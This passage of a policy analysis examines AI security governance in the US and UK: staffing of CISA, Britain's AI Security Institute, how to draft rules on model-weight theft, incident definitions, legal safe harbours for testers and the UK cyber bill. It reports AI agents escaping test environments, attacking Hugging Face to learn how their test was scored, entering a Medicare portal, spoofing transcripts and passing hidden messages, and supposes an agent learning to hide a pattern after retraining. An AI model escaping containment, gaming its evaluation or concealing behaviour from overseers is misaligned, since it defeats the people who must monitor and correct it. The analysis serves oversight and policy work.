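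The task force's announced members include nobody from CISA, a gap Geller (2026) pointed out the day after the announcement in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, public discussion of the group still did not mention CISA. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA's absence could hamper the task force's work with the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. CISA has spent years building relationships with these operators. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, and Michael and Kupor came from the technology business, so the task force will have to get its security expertise elsewhere.

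CISA still works on AI security, but with far fewer people. The order makes it jointly responsible for the testing process, CISA says it helps run Gold Eagle, and it co-wrote the October guidance on test environments. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. That is 70 times CAISI's yearly budget. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA would normally help policymakers understand new threats but now lacked "the bench strength".

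Concerns about expertise predate the task force. In May, four US officials and five industry representatives told POLITICO (2026) that they feared Cairncross was moving too slowly and lacked the technical knowledge to lead the response to AI models that can hack. The sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted the job for their own agency. Moussouris, under her own name, made a similar criticism of the Treasury, saying it had neither the mission nor the relationships to coordinate repairs. The Treasury does have relationships with the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos.

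### What security firms gain

Early access to a powerful model is the most valuable thing a security firm can get from these arrangements. Developers began the practice. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Its named partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, along with Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI has a similar coalition called Daybreak. Under the June order, the government now helps choose who receives covered models early.

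Early access does a lot of good. CrowdStrike's software runs on many companies' computers, so when CrowdStrike fixes a flaw in time, it protects all of them. But a firm that has the model two months before its competitors can also adapt its products first and advertise that it did. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and does not require the government to publish their names. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the Cybersecurity Coalition, listed the choice of partners among the questions the order leaves open.

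A head start also gives a firm more influence over policy. In August, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks joined more than 100 organisations in signing an open letter that called for a surge in AI-powered defence. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reported that a Palo Alto Networks executive spoke of a "generational shift" and that the company's leaders cited their own tests of frontier models. They may well be right, but a small firm or a university without the same models cannot repeat the tests, and the government's results are classified. When a firm with a head start next advises NIST on which controls to recommend, few people outside government will be able to contradict it.

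The letter also urged governments to pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money. Rural hospitals and small utilities need that help, but some of the money would go to companies that signed the letter, since they sell the protection.

The order could bring the firms federal business directly. It requires CISA to establish or expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools, and to help local authorities, small banks and hospitals get access to them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects more government purchasing and stronger demand for services that find flaws or test AI systems. The Center also says the order sets up a grant programme, but the order only calls for the White House budget office to check whether existing programmes have suitable money. It is therefore uncertain how much the firms will earn.

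Staff also move between agencies and firms. Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, later became SentinelOne's chief intelligence and public policy officer. Former officials know which arguments officials find useful and whom to call, but hiring them can also hurt a firm. In April 2025, Trump ordered the government to revoke Krebs's security clearance and suspend those of SentinelOne's staff pending a review, and Krebs left the company days later. Companies that need clearances and federal contracts have reason to be careful about criticising the officials they advise, which makes their advice less independent than it looks.

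### The British approach

Britain's AI Security Institute uses its own researchers to do much of what the American order divides among agencies and their partners. In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of how well Mythos could hack. The National Cyber Security Centre's work with government colleagues contributed to Britain's public code of practice on AI security.

The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, against CAISSI's $10 million. These figures are a fair comparison of the two countries' open, civilian testing bodies, but they understate American capacity because the NSA now leads the most sensitive testing and its spending on that is secret. If an experienced specialist cost $400,000 a year, employing 25 would use CAISSI's entire budget and leave no money for computers.

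Publicly funded testers also make mistakes. In July 2026 the institute lost control of models it was testing, as Irregular and OpenAI had, though an account of what the models did is now public. British testers also depend on foreign companies, because most of the strongest models are American and no British statute requires their developers to hand them over.

The institute kept that access at first after the June order, and was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late July. The framework the White House finished in August made future access less certain. In October, Conner listed among the open questions whether the framework prevents developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain would have to wait for Washington's permission or the public release, and its experts could no longer warn British companies in advance.

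### Building expertise or borrowing it

Governments find it hard to hire people who could earn several times as much at an AI developer or a large security firm. The US Tech Force, a recruitment programme that began in December 2025, had brought in 10 employees by late May, according to Defense One. The June order directed the personnel office to expand its hiring of security specialists. Agencies can offer interesting work and access to secret intelligence, but they cannot promise much job security now that the government has cut a third of CISA's staff.

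The government can act faster by using outside organizations' staff and systems than by building its own. The administration opened Gold Eagle 42 days after the order because Carnegie Mellon already had a platform and companies already had engineers. Building the same capacity would have taken years, during which models would have kept finding flaws. A government that needs more analysts for a few months is also better off hiring a firm than creating permanent posts.

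Governments have the strongest reason to build their own expertise where officials must judge the companies. A private adviser's contract can end, its best people may work next year for a developer they assessed, and voters cannot remove it. An agency answers to ministers or Congress and can compare many firms' claims. Even then, it needs enough specialists of its own to read test reports and recognise bad advice, because otherwise its officials have to trust whoever wrote the reports.

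Expertise can remain secret after it moves into government. The NSA employs many of the country's best code-breakers and hackers, but under the order it reveals neither its threshold nor its decisions. Some of that secrecy is necessary, but the White House could publish the framework's rules, the criteria for trusted partners and the partners' names without disclosing any test tasks. In June, Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that Trump had also told intelligence and military agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and help guard their models against foreign adversaries. RAND thought that developers would need such help to keep out the strongest states. As these partnerships deepen, it becomes more important that someone outside them can see who belongs and on what terms.

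## At which points in writing AI rules is security expertise needed?

Anyone who drafts an AI security rule has to decide which attackers it should stop, what its terms mean, whether it prescribes measures or results, how to test compliance, and what companies must report. Security specialists can improve all these decisions because they know how attacks happen and what defences cost. They have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept or what counts as fair treatment.

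Suppose a legislature writes, "Developers shall protect models from unauthorised access." An auditor could not apply this clause because it doesn't specify which attackers developers must protect against. A single password on a developer's servers protects its models from some people, but even the best security a private company can manage has failed if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights.

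### Naming the attacker

A security specialist would start by specifying the attacker, which the imaginary clause doesn't do. The same choice came up in drafting the EU's code of practice, and the final version lets developers specify most of the attackers themselves instead of setting RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) as a minimum.

Specialists can also identify attackers that a legislator might miss. For example, a cloud provider's technicians may be able to access a developer's model weights even though they don't work for the developer. The model can itself be an attacker, as when OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's own research clusters in 2026.

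The hypothetical clause could therefore name criminal groups, staff and contractors, and the AI systems a developer runs. It would leave out foreign states, which RAND thought no developer could reliably stop in 2024. A specialist can estimate what protection against states would cost and how long it would take, but legislators have to decide whether it is worth the money and the slower research.

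### Defining the terms

In a rule about access to a model, "model" could mean the weights or the service that customers use. Jailbreaking a chatbot and copying its weights both get a person something the developer did not intend to provide, but they require quite different defences. A clause about theft should say "weights" instead of "model" and "copying or altering" instead of "access".

"Unauthorised" is harder to define, as the American definition of a security incident shows. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, which governs federal agencies, defines an incident as an event that endangers, or is about to endanger, the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or a computer system "without lawful authority". An event also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. The Department of Homeland Security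 repeats this wording in its contract rules, in *3004.470-2 Definitions*, so a flaw in it affects contractors as well as agencies.

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST the federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Suppose a benefits office lets an agent delete duplicate records, and the agent deletes 3,000 genuine ones. The office could argue that the agent had permission to delete records and so did not act "without lawful authority". The office may have broken no policy either, if it wrote its policies for employees. It might then have no incident to report, although a hacker who deleted the same records would clearly have caused one.

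The gap is narrower when a stranger hijacks the agent through prompt injection, because the stranger had no authority to delete anything. It is widest when an agent goes wrong without an attacker. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told NIST that an agent can stray from its authorised purpose even when its credentials are valid and its permissions legitimate.

An office could close the gap for itself by writing an acceptable-use policy for agents, which would turn many of the agents' errors into violations. But a careful office would then have to report more incidents than one with no policy. It would be fairer to extend the definition to any harmful action outside the purpose for which the operator granted the agent its authority. Operators would have to write that purpose down beforehand so that they couldn't redefine it after something went wrong.

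Definitions can also be too broad. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) discusses a Michigan bill that requires large developers to treat "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. That phrase alone does not distinguish a criminal from a researcher who uses a model to examine a system with its owner's permission. The bill places duties on developers, not researchers, but a cautious developer might block researchers along with criminals.

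### Prescribing measures or results

A rule can prescribe results and leave the method to the company, or it can prescribe specific measures, which are easier to check but may go out of date. American law on federal agencies combines the two. Under the U.S. Code, agencies must provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a security failure would cause. The Department of Homeland Security can also issue compulsory instructions called binding operational directives. If attackers begin to exploit a flaw in a common program, a directive can order agencies to fix it by a certain date. Officials can later revise or withdraw the directive without changing the general duty.

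A law on AI developers could work the same way, with the required result stated in the statute and the measures in a list that a regulator can revise. Security specialists would help most with the list. A register of every copy of the weights will probably be useful for many years, but a particular kind of monitoring product may not. *Cybersecurity and privacy accountability mechanisms*, from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, offers some support for this approach. It recommended that federal AI policy make some measures compulsory, depending on the risk, rather than rely entirely on voluntary practices.

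Binding operational directives apply only to federal agencies and exclude national security systems. Congress would have to pass a law before officials could give such orders to private developers, and companies would probably want a way to challenge orders that were costly or technically mistaken.

### Testing compliance

The U.S. Code also lets the Department of Homeland Security search agencies' systems for threats and weaknesses without advance notice. Unannounced checks show how well defences work on an ordinary day, whereas a developer that knows the date of a test can put its best people on duty. With such a test and a duty to report, the imaginary clause might read:

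1. A developer shall prevent criminal groups, its own staff and contractors, and the AI systems it runs from copying or altering a frontier model's weights without approval.
2. The developer shall keep a register of every copy of the weights. Two named employees shall approve each transfer in writing beforehand.
3. At least once a year, an independent team shall try to copy a decoy file that the developer stores and protects in the same way as the weights. The developer shall not warn the staff on duty.
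4. The developer shall inform the regulator within 72 hours of discovering that any person or AI system has copied or altered the weights without approval, whether or not harm has followed.

An auditor could apply most of this rule. The developer has broken it if the register lists 12 copies and a search of the network finds 13, or if the developer transferred the weights 40 times and can show two approvals for only 38 transfers. The decoy file allows a realistic test without creating a stolen copy of the real weights. Unlike the three American state laws, the rule also requires the developer to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

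Compliance with the general duty to prevent theft is still impossible to prove. If the test team fails to copy the decoy, the auditor knows only that this team failed with the time and money it had. Specialists should therefore also help decide how skilled the team must be, how long it gets and which methods of attack it may try. For example, a test that forbids the team to trick employees reveals little about the risk from insiders.

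### Legal protection for outside testers

Unlike the team in the imaginary clause, independent researchers often lack the developer's permission, so they can break the law by looking for flaws. The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. The policy is not a law, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing a researcher.

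It also may not cover much AI testing. Suppose a researcher gets around the restrictions on a bank's chatbot to see whether it gives worse advice to people with foreign names. The researcher is looking for discrimination, which is not obviously a security flaw. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department to protect good-faith tests for harms such as bias, toxic content and misinformation. The protection would not cover extortion or copying large amounts of data. HackerOne also wanted the government to help develop common expectations for independent testing, and to adapt the legal arrangements for sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI flaws too.

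By October 2025 the department had not extended its policy, and HackerOne asked the White House science office to lead the effort instead. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for better legal conditions for good-faith research, had told NIST that testing helps guard against discrimination and inaccuracy as well as poor security. The federal policy clearly protects only part of the testing the council considers useful.

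Copyright law is another obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it refused one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), although the Justice Department had supported protection for researchers who test generative models for bias. The Office published its proposals for the next round on 28 October 2026.

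HackerOne has tried to fill the gap with a voluntary framework, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The framework helps only with companies that adopt it, and because it is a private commitment, it cannot prevent criminal prosecution.

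Leading AI developers set their own terms for outside researchers. Under its policy in January 2026, Anthropic asked researchers to do only what was needed to prove a flaw existed, and not to disclose it to anyone else without "notice" from the company. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network and commissioned their work. Such terms suit a researcher who wants a flaw fixed better than one who thinks the public should know how a model treats people.

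New state laws are unlikely to help soon. Disclose.io examined ten state bills on frontier AI and found that none had a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

In Britain, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access to computers a crime and has no special defence for good-faith researchers. The government has promised one, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), but has not published the bill. Security firms have a commercial interest in this defence because they sell testing, but it would also protect academics and journalists.

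Both countries' laws were written with human hackers in mind. The British offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, and the main American offences require intent. As a result, a researcher who deliberately tests a website without permission meets these conditions more easily than a developer whose agent accidentally breaks into a hospital's systems. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that American lawmakers and legal experts were considering the CFAA, Federal Trade Commission rules and new legislation as ways to hold developers liable, and that existing law might provide no clear answer.

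### Setting incident reports in the British bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the security rules for essential services, such as energy and health care, and for certain digital companies. MPs heard from specialists before they debated the clause on incident reports. On 3 February 2026, representatives of Cisco, Darktrace, NCC Group and Amazon appeared together before the committee for about 45 minutes, as recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2026).

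Two days later the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether machine learning had failed in a way "not previously observed in the relevant sector". The proposal would have covered failures that a company stopped before they did harm, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Such near misses can be useful warnings. OpenAI staff noticed some of their agents' unusual behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the agents turned to Hugging Face.

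But Spencer's wording would be hard to apply, because a hospital cannot know whether a failure is new to its sector if other hospitals keep theirs secret. A specialist might instead ask whether an AI system reached any computer, account or data outside its written permissions. Staff could answer that from their logs without knowing what had happened at other hospitals.

An amendment proposed in the House of Lords to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would narrow the definition of an incident from events "capable of" having an adverse effect to events "likely" to have one. Another, from Baroness Neville-Jones, would remove events that "could have had" a significant impact from the definition of a data-centre incident. According to the explanatory notes, the first change would match the tests of likelihood used later in the bill. It would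 also spare companies from reporting every small error that might have mattered.

The word "likely" is also hard to apply when a risk adds up over many tests. Suppose a company covered by the law accidentally leaves its AI test machines connected to the internet, and each test has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%, over 5,000 tests, and about 86% over 20,000. The open connection is capable of causing harm from the start, but whether harm is likely depends on how many tests one counts. A law could avoid this ambiguity by listing the near misses that companies must report, such as an unplanned internet connection on a machine that runs models with reduced safeguards.

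The government then announced larger changes. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised amendments on "loss-of-control" risks and AI-powered threats in a speech on 12 October. The amendments would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and ensure proper review of serious AI incidents.

The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help the government understand AI incidents and prevent them from recurring, and that secondary legislation and an industry consultation will follow. Many of the important definitions may therefore be written after Parliament has passed the bill, which would give security firms another chance to influence them while fewer MPs are paying attention.

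Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that whether compulsory reporting worked would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined an incident. Baker also wanted companies to monitor what agents do as they run, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. One of OpenAI's agents entered Australia's Medicare portal, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. Palo Alto Networks sells this kind of monitoring, but the argument is sound. The AI Security Institute was monitoring its systems and so detected its own incident within days, whereas cases at Irregular went unnoticed for months.

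Okta's Richard Wainwright asked the government to consider kill switches for agents. A law would need to define the term, because a company could shut down the model, cancel the agent's credentials or cut its network connection, each with different effects. Cancelling credentials, which is close to Okta's business, would not stop an agent that had stolen someone else's. A switch is also little use until someone detects the problem, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until nine days after its agents turned to Hugging Face.

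The amendment has also raised concerns about government power. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, had reported in September that the government was considering powers to limit who can use AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

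Britain has a practical reason to want such powers because it depends on American developers for access to their models. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testing bodies from accessing frontier models before the AI Security Institute resumed its tests in the autumn. A British statute might not solve this, since a developer could face a British order to hand over a model and an American order not to. Security specialists can advise on what an inspector needs to see, but the two governments would have to resolve the conflict between their orders.

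### Investigations and critical infrastructure

A U.S. bill would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI. A similar body for ordinary hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, brought together officials and private experts, including Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, to study major intrusions. The board could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

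Someone investigating an AI incident would need that power even more. Some transcripts from OpenAI's incident were spoofed, so investigators need the original network logs to compare with what the models wrote. They also need experts on intrusions and experts on models. Many of the best candidates work for companies that sell security products or depend on AI developers for income, so the law would need rules on conflicts of interest. The law should also protect evidence quickly, because companies often delete logs after a few weeks or months.

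Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed designating AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explains that companies in a designated sector get priority for federal help, including threat intelligence, security software and support after attacks, often free of charge. In an August 2026 report, the group says a single attack on AI systems could spread to several of the 16 existing sectors because so many organisations rely on the same few models.

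The group defines the AI sector broadly, to include model weights, data centres, chips and the platforms that run models. This makes sense for security because an attacker can reach a model through any of them, but some of the companies involved already belong to other sectors. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected frontier models to receive the designation eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, favoured CISA because it already manages eight sectors and works across the others. But CISA has lost a third of its staff, and the designation alone would not give it the people to protect another sector.

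### Would established practice have been enough?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks the 2026 incidents were largely failures of ordinary security. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, argue that developers neglected basic precautions and monitored their tests so poorly that they didn't notice most of the incidents until long afterwards. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, say that better isolation and monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion or limited the damage. They want any new law to address the risks those incidents demonstrated and to close gaps in existing law.

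Several security experts agree with much of this. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), former CISA official Matt Hartman said companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though with some loss of speed and capability. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne took the hacks seriously but objected to using them as evidence that AI would kill everyone. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, saying it did not explain how the swarm would break in, persist or escape the police.

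The tests at Irregular provide the strongest evidence for established practice, because a simple network check would have found the open connection. OpenAI's case supports the EFF on monitoring, because the company did not use its monitoring software on the tests. The case is less clear on isolation, because the agents got online again after staff rebuilt the service they first escaped through.

Security firms would still recognise this problem, because they have long studied live viruses in sealed environments, on the assumption that a virus will escape if it can. A developer could treat its agents the same way, but it would have to give them fewer tools and accept slower research.

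OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the incident somewhat differently, saying that the company's agents went beyond their intended boundaries "despite existing controls". This wording makes the company look less careless, but OpenAI's conclusion is close to the EFF's. It wants governments to require developers, the companies that run models and their users to secure the systems they control.

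US agencies accept part of each argument. Their October guidance covers both familiar controls on test environments and a newer task, searching for hidden messages between agents. When NIST asked about agents in January, it included uncompromised models that could still threaten security by pursuing the wrong objective or by meeting a goal in a way its designer did not intend. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they attacked Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored.

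The best evidence of a new problem comes from Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5, which often kept attacking despite clearer signs that its targets were real. But these experiments do not show that old controls would have failed to contain the model, because a closed network works whether or not the model treats its targets as real.

Established practice would probably have been enough for tests in most of the known cases, and lawmakers could require it now. An agent at work, however, needs email, websites and other people's systems to be useful. Strict permissions and fixed rules can limit the harm it does, but nobody has shown that they can stop it from misusing access its job requires. The incidents are also weak evidence about stronger models, which may find flaws in the isolation software.

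Some of the experts' reassurance goes further than the evidence. Johnson quotes a Bluesky post by Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, who saw "a zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves and running elsewhere, because they need computers that essentially exist only in data centres. That requirement makes an escape to thousands of home computers implausible. But criminals broke into rented machines at Fireworks' cloud provider in October, and an escaped model could in principle use stolen access to a data centre too. The owner would have a good chance of noticing, since such machines are expensive and in demand.

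### Harms that security expertise does not settle

An AI system can treat people unfairly without any security failure, such as stolen weights or poisoned data. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

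Suppose a prison uses a system that wrongly labels 10% of white prisoners and 20% of Black prisoners as dangerous. A security specialist can check that nobody has tampered with the system and that its logs are complete, which would help a prisoner challenge a decision. But the specialist cannot say which error rates are acceptable, or whether a prison should use such a system at all. Those are questions for equality law, elected politicians and the people affected.

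The parliamentary committee also thought that AI companies had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their products. Security expertise can help establish which company could have prevented a failure, but not who should pay for a lawful decision that ruins someone's career.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI. Security specialists could contribute a great deal on some of them, such as enforceable containment and incident reporting. They have less to offer on legal redress, or on the first gap listed, defining the harms and the acceptable risks. If a model could help find cures for diseases but also gave criminals a 1% better chance of shutting down a power grid, specialists could try to check the 1% figure, but they could not decide whether the benefit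 was worth the risk.

A misaligned model with no attacker is a partial exception. Security controls can limit what it can access, and monitoring may reveal what it does. But suppose a purchasing agent learns to favour suppliers whose invoices are easiest to process, even when they charge more. It uses its own credentials, pays registered accounts and stays below every limit, so security controls would not stop it. Someone would have to compare its choices with the company's aims, find out why it made them, and check whether retraining had changed its behaviour or only taught it to hide the pattern.
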